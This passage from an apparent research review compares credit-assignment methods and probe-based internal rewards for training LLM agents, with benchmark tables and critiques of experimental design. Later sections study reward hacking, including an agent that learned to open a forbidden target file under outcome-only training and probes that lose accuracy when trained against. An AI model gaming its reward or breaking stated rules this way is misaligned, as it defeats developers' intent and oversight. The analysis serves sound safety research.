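Most of the gain over GRPO again comes from turn-level values, and VETTA's token-level credit adds between 1 and 7 points. The paper's error margins come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. That variation may be considerable, since PPO with turn-level values solved 82.3% of WebShop tasks with the same 7B model in Liang and colleagues' experiments, more than VETTA did.

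On ALFWorld, the small critic took a median of 19.7 seconds per update, compared with 152 seconds for a critic with all 28 layers. The agent trained with the small critic also succeeded more often.

### Fixed probes and scorers that keep learning

Kim and colleagues fit PAIR's probes once, so the probes can give useful scores from the first update, whereas scorers that learn during training cannot. On WebShop, iStar's scorer and its reference start as the same model, so every log-ratio is zero until the scorer has learned from some ranked attempts. SAPO's value estimates were also poor at first, but their correlation with the rewards agents received rose steadily during training.

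This slow start matters most on hard tasks. When tasks are scored only as success or failure, groups without a success give iStar no pairs to learn from. A value estimate can learn from failures, but if it is trained only on failures, it falls towards zero everywhere. PAIR could still tell turns apart in such groups, provided its labelled examples resemble the task.

Noisy outcomes also slow learning. Wang and colleagues found that PPO with a learned critic scored 58.4 on medical advice, compared with 65.1 for RLOO, which has no critic. They attribute such results to erratic user behavior, which makes outcomes hard to predict. The contrast with SAPO suggests that value estimates work best when the environment responds consistently, as ALFWorld and WebShop do.

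Continued learning has the advantage of training the scorer on the agent's current behaviour, including its mistakes. PAIR learns about errors from turns that GPT-4o-mini rewrote, whereas a value estimate learns from prefixes that the agent itself contaminated and from what happened next. If asking Rossi about the second item often rescues a failing attempt, the value after that question is higher than the value before it, so the repair gets positive credit even though it contradicts the plan. However, none of these studies tests repair turns separately, and a value estimate can learn to reward repairs only if the agent sometimes makes them and then succeeds.

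Temporal-difference errors also depend less on how easy the task is than a probe's scores do. If a value estimate is too high by the same amount throughout an attempt and $\gamma$ is 1, the excess cancels when training subtracts one turn's value from the next turn's. It remains only in the last turn's error, part of which GAE passes back to earlier turns.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) refit a linear probe on the policy's hidden states after every policy update, using the outcomes of recent attempts. Their method, POISE, uses the probe to predict the average reward on a prompt, which serves as a baseline for judging each answer. On mathematics, coding, tool calling and instruction following, the probe was about as accurate as a separate critic the size of the policy, and often more accurate. Because the prediction depends on the agent's answer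 as well as the prompt, a good answer could raise its own baseline and lose some of its credit. POISE therefore takes each answer's baseline from a second attempt at the same prompt.

POISE gives the whole answer one advantage, so it doesn't assign credit to individual turns. But it shows that a developer can keep a probe up to date with very little extra compute and without labelled turns. Fitting such a probe to the value before each turn would combine PAIR's low-compute access to activations with SAPO's ability to learn from later consequences.

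A learned score can predict outcomes well and still be misleading. Zhang classifies critics and probability ratios as predictive proxies, because a turn may accompany success without causing it. For example, an agent might thank the customer mainly in conversations that are already going well, and a scorer could learn to reward the thanks. A developer could check for this by branching the conversation just before the turn, as RTPO does.

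## How internal rewards compare with outcome-only training

Most methods that learn values or follow the agent's predictions beat outcome-only training in their own papers. There is less evidence for using a probe on activations as the reward, and most of it comes from one experiment with PAIR. Two later studies help show what such an experiment should control for and what a turn-level reward could still improve, though neither tested PAIR.

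### PAIR against fifteen other methods

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 16 methods, separately on GTA and ToolBench. Each run lasted 500 updates, with three random seeds per method. Twelve of the methods use the same GRPO procedure and differ only in the reward, which comes from PAIR, one of nine other internal scorers, a GPT-4o-mini judge, or a single success-or-failure score at the end. The judge reads the task and the record so far and rates the latest turn from 1 to 10. The other four methods (IGPO, TIPS, Tree-GRPO and AT²PO) also change the training algorithm.

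The table gives the average success rate and its standard deviation across seeds. The other internal scorers appear in a later table.

| Method | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.249 ± 0.042 | 0.450 ± 0.025 |
| PAIR without the momentum term | 0.230 | 0.415 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.239 ± 0.042 | 0.420 ± 0.028 |
| IGPO | 0.201 ± 0.052 | 0.395 ± 0.032 |
| Tree-GRPO | 0.193 ± 0.058 | 0.394 ± 0.035 |
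| AT²PO | 0.187 ± 0.055 | 0.381 ± 0.034 |
| TIPS | 0.186 ± 0.058 | 0.348 ± 0.035 |
| Outcome only | 0.185 ± 0.055 | 0.388 ± 0.035 |

PAIR scored highest on both benchmarks, followed by the judge. PAIR beat outcome-only training by 0.064 on GTA and 0.062 on ToolBench. All the scores are fairly low. For comparison, *ReGRPO* (2026) reports 46.6% answer accuracy on GTA for an agent built on GPT-4, although the scoring rules may differ.

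IGPO and TIPS clearly beat their baselines on search questions but gained little or nothing on ToolBench. The benchmark may suit them badly, since its reference answers are long texts that another language model wrote, and the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of progress.

### How much of the lead could be chance

Kim and colleagues scored 53 GTA tasks per run, so PAIR's lead over outcome-only training amounts to between three and four tasks. Its lead over the judge is about half a task.

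The variation between seeds gives a rough test of whether the lead of internal rewards over outcome-only training could be due to chance. The lead is 1.6 times its standard error (the typical chance variation in the difference) on GTA and 2.5 times on ToolBench. With only three seeds per method, it would have to be about 2.8 times to pass the usual 5% test. Neither result passes, though ToolBench comes close and internal rewards lead on both benchmarks. Their leads over the judge are weaker, at 0.3 and 1.4 standard errors.

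The choice of checkpoint adds another uncertainty. Kim and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they seem to have used the test tasks to pick the best of each run's ten checkpoints.

Picking the highest of ten noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If the true success rate is 20%, a score on 53 tasks has a standard error of about 0.055. If their errors were independent, the best score among ten equally good versions would be about 0.085 too high on average, which is more than PAIR's lead over outcome-only training. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all ten versions are tested on the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones.

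Picking the peak checkpoint helped every method, but it probably helped more when a method's performance varied more between checkpoints. PAIR's performance did vary, and Kim and colleagues justify the rule partly for that reason. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of tasks would remove the problem.

### Figures that do not match

The paper describes a data split that leaves 46 GTA records for testing, but its final evaluation includes 53 tasks, even after excluding those whose answer is an image file. At least seven scored tasks must therefore come from outside the 46. If they come from the 183 records used to fit the probes, PAIR's scorer had already been trained on their reference solutions.

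The ToolBench figures have a similar problem. An appendix gives a range of 0.34 to 0.41 for the scores of the 16 methods, but the two best methods score higher in the main results, with 0.420 for the judge and 0.450 for PAIR. The appendix may describe an earlier round of experiments.

Many of ToolBench's web services no longer work, so Kim and colleagues replay stored responses from each task's reference solution. When the agent calls the same tool with slightly different arguments, the software can return the closest stored response. When it finds no match, it returns an error, so an agent that tries a different but valid solution will often fail. Since the labels for PAIR's probes come from the same reference solutions, PAIR may partly teach the agent to follow the reference, which helps more in this set-up than it would with real services.

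GPT-4o-mini scores the agent's final answer 1, 0.5 or 0 by comparing it with the reference. Kim and colleagues adopted this approach because every method they tried got at most 0.03 with exact matching. The same model, with a different prompt, is the judge in training. Any preferences common to both uses would favor the agent trained with that judge, so they are no reason to doubt PAIR's lead.

### Whether the other methods had a fair chance

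All 16 methods used the settings that worked for PAIR, including the very low learning rate that kept its rewards from saturating. Outcome-only training uses a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, which cannot saturate in that way, so it might have worked with a much higher learning rate, and the model might have learned more in 500 updates. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate about 170 times as high for the same kind of fine-tuning (LoRA), though with a different model and larger batches.

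Small batches also put outcome-only training at a disadvantage. Each update uses four attempts at a single task, and with a success rate of 18.5%, all four get the same reward in at least 44% of updates. Outcome-only training can't learn from these ties. PAIR's fractional scores almost never tie, so nearly every group is useful for training. This is an advantage of a dense reward, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain with several tasks in each update.

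It is also unclear how the outcome reward worked on ToolBench during training. If it used exact matching, with a success rate of 3% or less, then at least 88% of groups would have tied and the outcome-only agent would have learned almost nothing.

The comparison with the other internal scorers is also flawed, because PAIR's reward included the softening and the momentum term while the other probes supplied their raw scores. Without these additions, PAIR scored 0.230 on GTA and the attention probe on all layers scored 0.222, a difference of less than half a task. On ToolBench, raw PAIR scored 0.415 and the best of the other internal scorers scored 0.403.

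Raw PAIR also scored slightly below the judge on both benchmarks. A developer could apply the same softening and momentum to the judge's ratings, so PAIR's lead over the judge may come more from this transformation than from better underlying scores. Matching a judge at a small fraction of the cost would still be useful.

Kim and colleagues tuned the momentum scale on GTA and used the same value on ToolBench, where PAIR's lead was statistically stronger. Tuning to the test tasks therefore can't easily explain the ToolBench result.

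### Accurate probes that trained poorly

The results for the other probes are harder to explain. If a reward's accuracy determined how well it trains an agent, the agent's success should rise with the reward's AUROC. The table orders eight of the ten internal scorers by AUROC on ToolBench.

| Scorer | AUROC, GTA | Success, GTA | AUROC, ToolBench | Success, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-C | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.595 | 0.403 |
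| *Lookback Lens* | 0.875 | 0.181 | 0.730 | 0.393 |
| Mean-pooled hidden state | 0.885 | 0.180 | 0.737 | 0.392 |
| Head entropy | 0.882 | 0.199 | 0.756 | 0.387 |
| Hidden state + attention | 0.898 | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.378 |
| Last-token hidden state | 0.897 | 0.137 | 0.765 | 0.384 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.903 | 0.222 | 0.777 | 0.361 |
| PAIR | 0.922 | 0.249 | 0.813 | 0.450 |
| *Outcome only, for comparison* | – | 0.185 | – | 0.388 |

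On ToolBench, among the seven scorers other than PAIR, the more accurate scorers trained worse agents, with almost no exceptions. Most of the differences between agents are well within the variation between seeds, so this pattern may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a higher AUROC makes a better reward. CoE-C ranked turns only a little better than guessing and still trained the third-best agent of all 16.

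On GTA, the last-token probe had an AUROC of almost 0.90, but the agent trained with it scored 0.137, well below outcome-only training. Kim and colleagues argue that hidden-state probes penalise repair turns, which would explain the low score. They found attention probes more robust to earlier mistakes, and agents trained with those probes scored much higher on GTA, at 0.222 using all layers and 0.215 using only the last layer.

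The result was reversed on ToolBench, where the hidden-state probes scored between 0.384 and 0.392, about the same as outcome-only training, and the two attention probes scored 0.361 and 0.347. If resistance to earlier mistakes were the main thing that made a probe a good reward, the attention probes should have scored higher on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different kinds of error each benchmark produces, but they do not test this.

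### Transfer to a question-answering benchmark

Kim and colleagues also tested the GTA-trained agents on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, without further training. PAIR ranked first among the 16 methods. Head entropy, the last-layer attention probe and *Lookback Lens* came close behind, the hidden-state probes were in the middle, and the judge, IGPO, TIPS and the two tree methods were at the bottom.

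The researchers conclude that attention carries over to new tasks better than hidden states do, because it reflects how the model processes text rather than what the text is about. The ranking is consistent with this, but the agents were tested on HotpotQA after training had ended, so no scorer was used there. The test shows how well the agents' habits carried over, and a probe could fail on HotpotQA even if the agent it trained did well.

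The ranking also differs a great deal from the one on GTA. The judge fell from second place to near the bottom, and *Lookback Lens* rose from the middle to near the top. Some of this difference is probably noise, because many methods were only one or two tasks apart on GTA.

### A control with random rewards

The 16 methods don't include a random reward as a control, which matters for a Qwen model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment where random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on a newer mathematics exam.

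Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's clipping may amplify habits the model already had, or the model may have memorised parts of the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%.

Kim and colleagues used a general Qwen2.5 model on tool-use tasks, where the same thing may not happen. Several probes also performed poorly, so not every dense reward helps. Still, a random control would be easy to add. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives each response a reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, regardless of quality. A similar control for PAIR would replace each turn's score with a random number from the same range.

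### Spreading credit evenly or aiming it

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues designed a more tightly controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, which resemble Yusuf Rossi's. For each seed, they used the same batch of attempts for every version of the reward, so only the credit differed. This works for only one update, because after that each agent would produce different attempts.

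The binary reward is the usual outcome reward of 0 or 1. The graded reward also gives partial credit based on how much of the database the agent changed correctly. Two versions move this graded credit onto particular turns, one onto the turns where the database came closer to the correct result and the other, in the same amounts, onto random turns.

The table shows the share of required database changes that the agent got right on 19 new tasks. The random-turn version has four seeds and the others have five.

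| Reward | Where the credit goes | Correct changes | Change from the untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.522 | – |
| Binary | Every turn | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Graded | Every turn | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Graded, three levels only | Every turn | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Graded | Turns that made progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Graded | Random turns | 0.513 | −0.016 |

The graded reward beat the binary one by 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.149. This was probably because fewer groups tied. Attempts differed in reward in about 90% of groups with the graded reward and in 65% with the binary one. A graded reward with only three levels kept almost all of the gain. Both the graded and binary rewards spread credit evenly over the attempt, so the gain did not come from scoring individual turns.

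This suggests comparing PAIR with a stronger baseline. Kim and colleagues already grade ToolBench answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 when they test the agents. Training the baseline with those grades as its outcome reward would show how much of PAIR's lead a better final score could provide.

Crediting the turns that made progress lost the whole benefit. It scored 0.053 below even credit, despite using more information, and lowered the official success rate from 40.3% to 34.0%. Crediting random turns did about as badly. The confidence interval for the difference between the two on these tasks is wide (−0.07 to +0.10), so choosing the right turns could still have a moderate benefit.

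Zhou and colleagues also measured the noise in such evaluations by testing four trained agents a second time on the same tasks. The scores changed by +0.061, −0.042, +0.112 and +0.159. Most of these changes are at least as large as PAIR's lead over outcome-only training. Kim and colleagues removed one source of this noise by always selecting the agent's most probable next word, but the repeated tests show why competing agents need to be tested side by side.

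### Why concentrated credit failed

Zhou and colleagues explain these results by *coverage*, the share of necessary turns that receive any credit. In Rossi's case, a correct exchange depends on several lookups, but only the exchange changes the database, so a signal based on database changes gives that one turn all the credit. This happened in 98% of the attempts they examined, even though successful attempts needed a chain of five to eight tool calls.

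Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1. Even credit gives +1 to each lookup and to the exchange. Concentrated credit gives +1 to the exchange and nothing to the lookups, so training reinforces submitting exchanges but not finding the order numbers they require. Moving the credit to a random turn only changes which turn gets reinforced.

Giving every turn equal credit often assigns the wrong sign to an individual turn, but over many attempts it still reinforces a lookup that makes success more likely. Always giving that turn zero credit would never reinforce it.

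Zhou and colleagues define the *verifier information density* as

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of turns the task requires and $k$ is the number whose correctness the checker can show. With $k = 1$ and $C$ between 5 and 8, the density on τ²-bench is between about 0.12 and 0.20.

They varied this density in a small artificial task where a simple policy chooses one of ten actions in each of twelve turns. Some turns are necessary, and a correct choice in one counts only if all the earlier necessary choices were correct too. Targeted credit gave a separate training signal for each turn that the checker could see. At five densities rising from 0 to 1, the score with targeted credit minus the score with even credit was −0.43, −0.36, −0.27, −0.11 and +0.36. The two scores were equal at a density of about 0.81. For chains of four to ten necessary turns, they were equal at densities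 between 0.75 and 0.91.

Targeted credit therefore clearly outperformed even credit, but only when at least about four-fifths of the chain was visible to the checker. The exact threshold is specific to this artificial task. When the researchers raised the density for a real model by supplying correct answers about the lookups, targeted credit still did no better than even credit.

### Other benchmarks and models

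The result held on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where software checks the state of the tools after each of the user's requests. This checker can assess only about two steps in a chain of five or six, a density of about 0.4. With Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, putting credit on the steps it could assess lowered success by 0.036 compared with spreading credit evenly, and putting it on random steps lowered success by 0.034. The difference between these two versions is estimated more precisely than on τ²-bench, with a margin of about 0.03 either way.

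A third test used ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-use model from the Llama family. Over 32 seeds, concentrated credit lowered success by 0.048 (confidence interval 0.033 to 0.063). This is strong evidence that the effect is not limited to Qwen models.

Zhou and colleagues then varied how many of ToolACE's turns shared the credit, while keeping the total the same:

| Turns that share the credit | Success compared with sharing among all turns |
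|---|---|
| One | −0.048 |
| About three, those the checker can assess | −0.017 |
| About three, at random | −0.003 |
| Every tool call, five or six | +0.010 |

Success rose as more of the chain received credit, and the gap closed once every tool call had a share. Standard GRPO gives each turn the full advantage rather than a share, which raised success by another 0.033. So part of the harm in the earlier comparisons comes from reducing the total credit, not only from concentrating it.

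The choice of credit made no visible difference for weaker agents such as Qwen3-4B, which completed the necessary chain of calls in only 24% of its τ²-bench attempts, compared with about 70% for the 14B model. A single update also provides little evidence about the effect over hundreds of updates, when the benefits of accurate credit would have longer to accumulate.

### What this means for a scorer that rates every turn

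These results do not refute PAIR. The progress-based credit that failed gave every lookup zero, whereas PAIR can reward a good lookup as readily as a good exchange. In the artificial task, turn-level credit won only when every necessary turn received a signal. Zhou and colleagues expect learned scorers to help to the extent that they restore credit to the rest of the chain.

One of their own experiments also suggests this. They credited each turn with all the progress from that turn onwards, so early lookups received credit for later success. Over five seeds on BFCL, this scored highest of the eight versions tested. It scored 0.025 higher than dividing the same total evenly among the turns, though the confidence interval includes zero. *DeepSeekMath* passes credit back in a similar way by summing rewards.

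But rating every turn doesn't guarantee that every turn gets useful credit. If most turns in a group score close to the average and a few score far from it, standardising leaves most of the credit on those few. The effective number of turns that carry credit is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k |A_k|\big)^2}{\sum_k A_k^2}$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage of turn $k$. It equals the number of turns when all advantages have the same size, and 1 when a single turn has all the credit. The improving attempt from the earlier example had advantages of +0.15, −0.95 and +1.50, which gives 2.1 out of 3. Kim and colleagues could compute this number for PAIR's training runs.

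A more direct test would be to score each attempt as usual, then shuffle PAIR's rewards among its turns at random. In the same example, rewards of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.82 might become 0.82, 0.55 and 0.33. The total and spread would stay the same, but the rewards would no longer match the turns they were computed for. If training worked equally well, PAIR's benefit could not come from identifying the right turns.

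The shuffle has to come after the momentum term, because reordering the raw scores would also change the total. In the example, reversing the raw scores lowers the total from 1.70 to 1.43.

Two further versions would help explain the result. One would give every turn its attempt's average reward, to show whether PAIR mainly distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The other would shuffle the rewards among all attempts at a task, which would remove that information too and provide a random control with realistic values. All versions should start from the same attempts and be tested on the same tasks at the same time, following Zhou and colleagues.

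### Evidence from dialogue

There is some evidence that it matters which turns get the credit in conversation. In the ITPO experiments, a random split of the credit did worse than the learned split. The random split is close to the shuffled control, although it may have concentrated the credit more or less than the learned split did.

*EIBench* (2026) reports a much larger effect for agents that respond to a person's emotions in a simulated conversation. An agent trained with a reward for each turn and another at the end scored +22.4 on average. With only the final reward, the average was −4.9, and training stopped improving after about 80 updates. The method subtracts an attempt's average turn reward from each turn's reward, so the turn rewards shift credit within the attempt without changing its total. Removing them also removes information about the conversation, so the comparison shows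 that this information is valuable but not that each turn needs its own share of it. Shuffling the turn rewards would test whether each turn does.

In tool use, a chain of lookups fails if any one is missing, so every lookup deserves credit, whereas in a conversation one well-judged reply can sometimes make up for several ordinary ones. This difference may explain part of the contrast.

### What outcome-only training already improves

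A turn-level reward is most useful if it teaches something that the outcome reward does not. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what agents learn from outcomes alone. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared its individual turns with those of the model before this training.

The researchers could score each turn reliably in two tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes, and they could calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program each turn, sees the test results and revises it, and the score is the share of tests passed. The researchers put both models in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each and compared the average scores.

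| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| All situations: trained agent chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| After an error: trained agent chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from the error onwards, untrained | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from the error onwards, trained | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training raised the agent's overall success but did not improve its average turn, and may have made it slightly worse. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of a single turn fell by 0.097. The trained agent did better than the untrained model after errors and late in an attempt, but often did worse early on.

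The errors in this test were artificial. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that led away from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model damaged the program. A check on BFCL used real mistakes from 191 records that ended in a failed tool call, about half from each model. The trained agent corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

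The score for programs may also undervalue some sensible turns. An agent that will see test results can reasonably submit a rough program first to find out what fails. That turn would score lower even though it wasn't a mistake. This objection applies less to FrozenLake, where the calculated values already account for later moves.

PAIR is designed mainly to keep a probe from penalizing repairs, but agents already learn to repair mistakes through outcome-only training. A hidden-state probe that penalizes repairs could therefore undo one of the main things agents learn from the outcome reward, which may be part of why the last-token probe did so badly on GTA. Internal rewards could help more on ordinary turns, especially early ones, but the accuracy of PAIR's probes on those turns is still unknown.

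### When denser rewards helped

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether more detailed credit would help. On FrozenLake, they rewarded each move according to its exact value. This largely removed a weakness of outcome-only training, which lost its advantage when the agent had few turns. GiGPO and PPO also helped there.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that a Qwen3-4B agent solved at least once in eight attempts, with either a quarter or all of the usual number of turns. The last row is a variant of outcome-only training.

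| Training | FrozenLake, quarter | FrozenLake, full | BFCL, quarter | BFCL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 3.0 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 28.7 | 72.4 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| GiGPO | 38.4 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 80.0 | 4.2 | 33.4 |
| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 8.5 | 30.8 |

FrozenLake suits these methods because the same positions recur often, which GiGPO needs, and the outcome of a move is easy to predict, which helps PPO's critic. On BFCL, neither method made much difference with few turns. With the full number of turns, PPO was about three points ahead of GRPO for both the 4B and 8B models, so its critic may have helped slightly. GiGPO was one point ahead with the 4B model and 1.5 points behind with the 8B model.

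GPT-5.6-Sol, also tested as a judge of each turn, did not provide consistently useful rewards, particularly on BFCL. Even a model much stronger than the agent may therefore struggle to recognise a good tool call from the record so far. This makes PAIR's close match with the weaker GPT-4o-mini judge less impressive, although the two experiments used different tasks.

The variant in the last row, which Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix, needs no turn scores. For each group of attempts, the software draws a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum, tells the agent the limit and gives a reward of 0 if the agent doesn't finish within it. A tight limit leaves few turns for fixing mistakes, so an early mistake is more likely to make the attempt fail. On average across four benchmarks and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised the success rate by 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of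 the turns and raised it slightly when they had the full number. On FrozenLake, it also kept the quality of single turns from falling during training. On BFCL with a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix, using only the outcome reward, improved on ordinary GRPO by more than GiGPO or PPO did.

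## What happens when the agent is trained to raise its own score

A high AUROC means a probe ranks the agent's existing turns well. When the probe's score becomes the reward, training makes high-scoring turns more common, including incorrect ones that the probe scores too high. The score can rise while the agent gets no better at its task, or gets worse. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward without doing more of what the developer wanted.

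### Why an accurate score can fail as a reward

Suppose half of an agent's turns are correct, and a probe scores each correct turn at 0.90. It scores most wrong turns at 0.10 and the remaining wrong turns, which make up 2% of all turns, at 0.99. The probe's AUROC is 0.96.

Now suppose the developer trains the agent on this score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. As with implicit rewards, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further:

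| Kind of turn | Score | Before training | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 50% | 91% | 22% |
| Wrong, with a low score | 0.10 | 48% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Wrong, but overrated | 0.99 | 2% | 9% | 78% |
| *Average score* | | *0.52* | *0.91* | *0.97* |

Moderate training nearly doubles the share of correct turns. Stronger training raises the score further but makes most turns wrong, because some wrong turns score slightly higher than correct ones.

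He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a similar rise and fall with rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. They theorize that such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps only when its confidence matches correctness. PAIR is partly protected because its probes learn from reference solutions, but the probes still make errors that training can amplify.

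Training also changes the activations that the probe reads. Let $s_\theta(\tau)$ be the score of an attempt $\tau$ when the probe reads the current policy. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The first part makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The second changes the network so that the same text scores higher, which does not directly improve the agent's behaviour. PAIR passes its score to GRPO as a plain number, so its training uses only the first part. The activations still change because every update alters the network that produces them.

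### An excellent probe that made a poor reward

In the Stanford student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested the same probe as a predictor and as a reward. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model wrote one solution per problem, without tools or further turns, and software could check each answer exactly.

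After ordinary outcome training, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.982. Its average AUROC within a problem was 0.927, so unlike many of the probes discussed earlier, it did more than separate easy problems from hard ones. Using it to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

The researchers then used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 updates. One run started from the outcome-trained model and the other from an earlier version trained only on example solutions. The checker's result is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0 otherwise.

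| Update | Outcome-trained start: probe | Outcome-trained start: checker | Earlier start: probe | Earlier start: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The headline losses of 25 and 22 points come from different measures. The 25-point loss is the fall in the checker's result in the first run. The 22-point loss is the fall in the accuracy of the model's first answer in the second run, from 29.0% to 7.3%. In the first run, that accuracy fell by 31 points.

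Yeung and Ramaswamy trace much of the failure to surface features that accompanied correct solutions in the probe's training data. In the second run, training the agent on the probe's score made these features universal, and their correlation with correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

This is strong evidence that a high AUROC, even within problems, does not make a score safe to train on. But the model is very small, and the researchers did not repeat the reward experiment with their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also trained more aggressively than Kim and colleagues, with a learning rate about 33 times as high and a drift penalty one-tenth as large.

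### Fewer false claims in long answers

The main success comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled examples for the probes. The method then works in four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
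2. When a claim looks false, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, they read a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the new text.
4. The reward multiplies this score by the starting model's own ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.

After 360 updates, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims) than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model writing fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from fixing individual claims, and 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer, which made the text after them more accurate. The system used the probes to choose each fix from 32 candidates.

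Much of this benefit does not require training on the score. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the project, reports that inserting the untrained model's fixes gave a 24.9% reduction through their effect on later text. The 58% is therefore the combined effect of training, monitoring and selection.

The probes stayed informative after training. Fixes selected by probes reading the trained model succeeded about as often as fixes selected by probes reading the frozen copy, though this test used only one training seed. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious.

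Gemini labelled the probes' training examples and also graded the final answers, so its grades could miss errors that the probes had learned from its labels. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that further training might make the probes less reliable.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with such probes for the first 300 updates, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

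### A robot that scored higher without succeeding more

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 ICML abstract, tests an internal reward over many physical actions by a simulated robot. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, scores possible movements. The software selects high-scoring ones without training the robot's policy.

The selected movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, while the unmodified policy succeeded in all four. Choosing movements at random also gave one success in four, so the selection procedure, rather than the internal reward, may have caused much of the drop.

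With so few episodes, a gap as large as one success against four would arise by chance about one time in seven. The result is a useful example of a score rising without better performance, but weak evidence about how often this happens. It also provides no evidence about changes in activations, since the policy stayed fixed.

### Reading the current policy or a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues took their readings from a frozen model but did not test whether freezing it mattered. A second Goodfire paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests this. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to solve number puzzles through repeated tool calls. The agent could read the numbers from one file but was instructed in the prompt not to open another file containing the target.

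When the agent was trained with an ordinary outcome reward, the share of attempts in which it opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score for forbidden tool calls from the outcome reward nearly eliminated this behaviour, and the agent solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Using a score based on a random direction in the activations did not help, so the improvement depended on what the score measured.

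The experiment compared three ways of computing the score. The first read the current policy and let the gradient pass through the score, and thus included the second part of the equation above. The second also read the current policy but blocked this gradient, as PAIR does. The third used a separate, larger frozen model to read the agent's text. Averaged over three seeds, all three suppressed the forbidden behaviour.

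The versions differed in how well the original probe still worked. Its balanced accuracy started at 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. After 150 updates, it had fallen to 0.57 when the gradient passed through the score, but only to 0.87–0.90 in the other versions. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97–0.98.

The agents also behaved better on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although they weren't trained on those puzzles. The honest success rate was 26% before training, 48–60% after training with scores from the current policy, and 71% after training with scores from the frozen model. The frozen model's advantage over the current policy may come from using a larger reader rather than from freezing it.

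A second experiment used a frozen copy of the same model, which makes the comparison cleaner. Fel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in single answers, with no outcome reward. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with one seed per setting:

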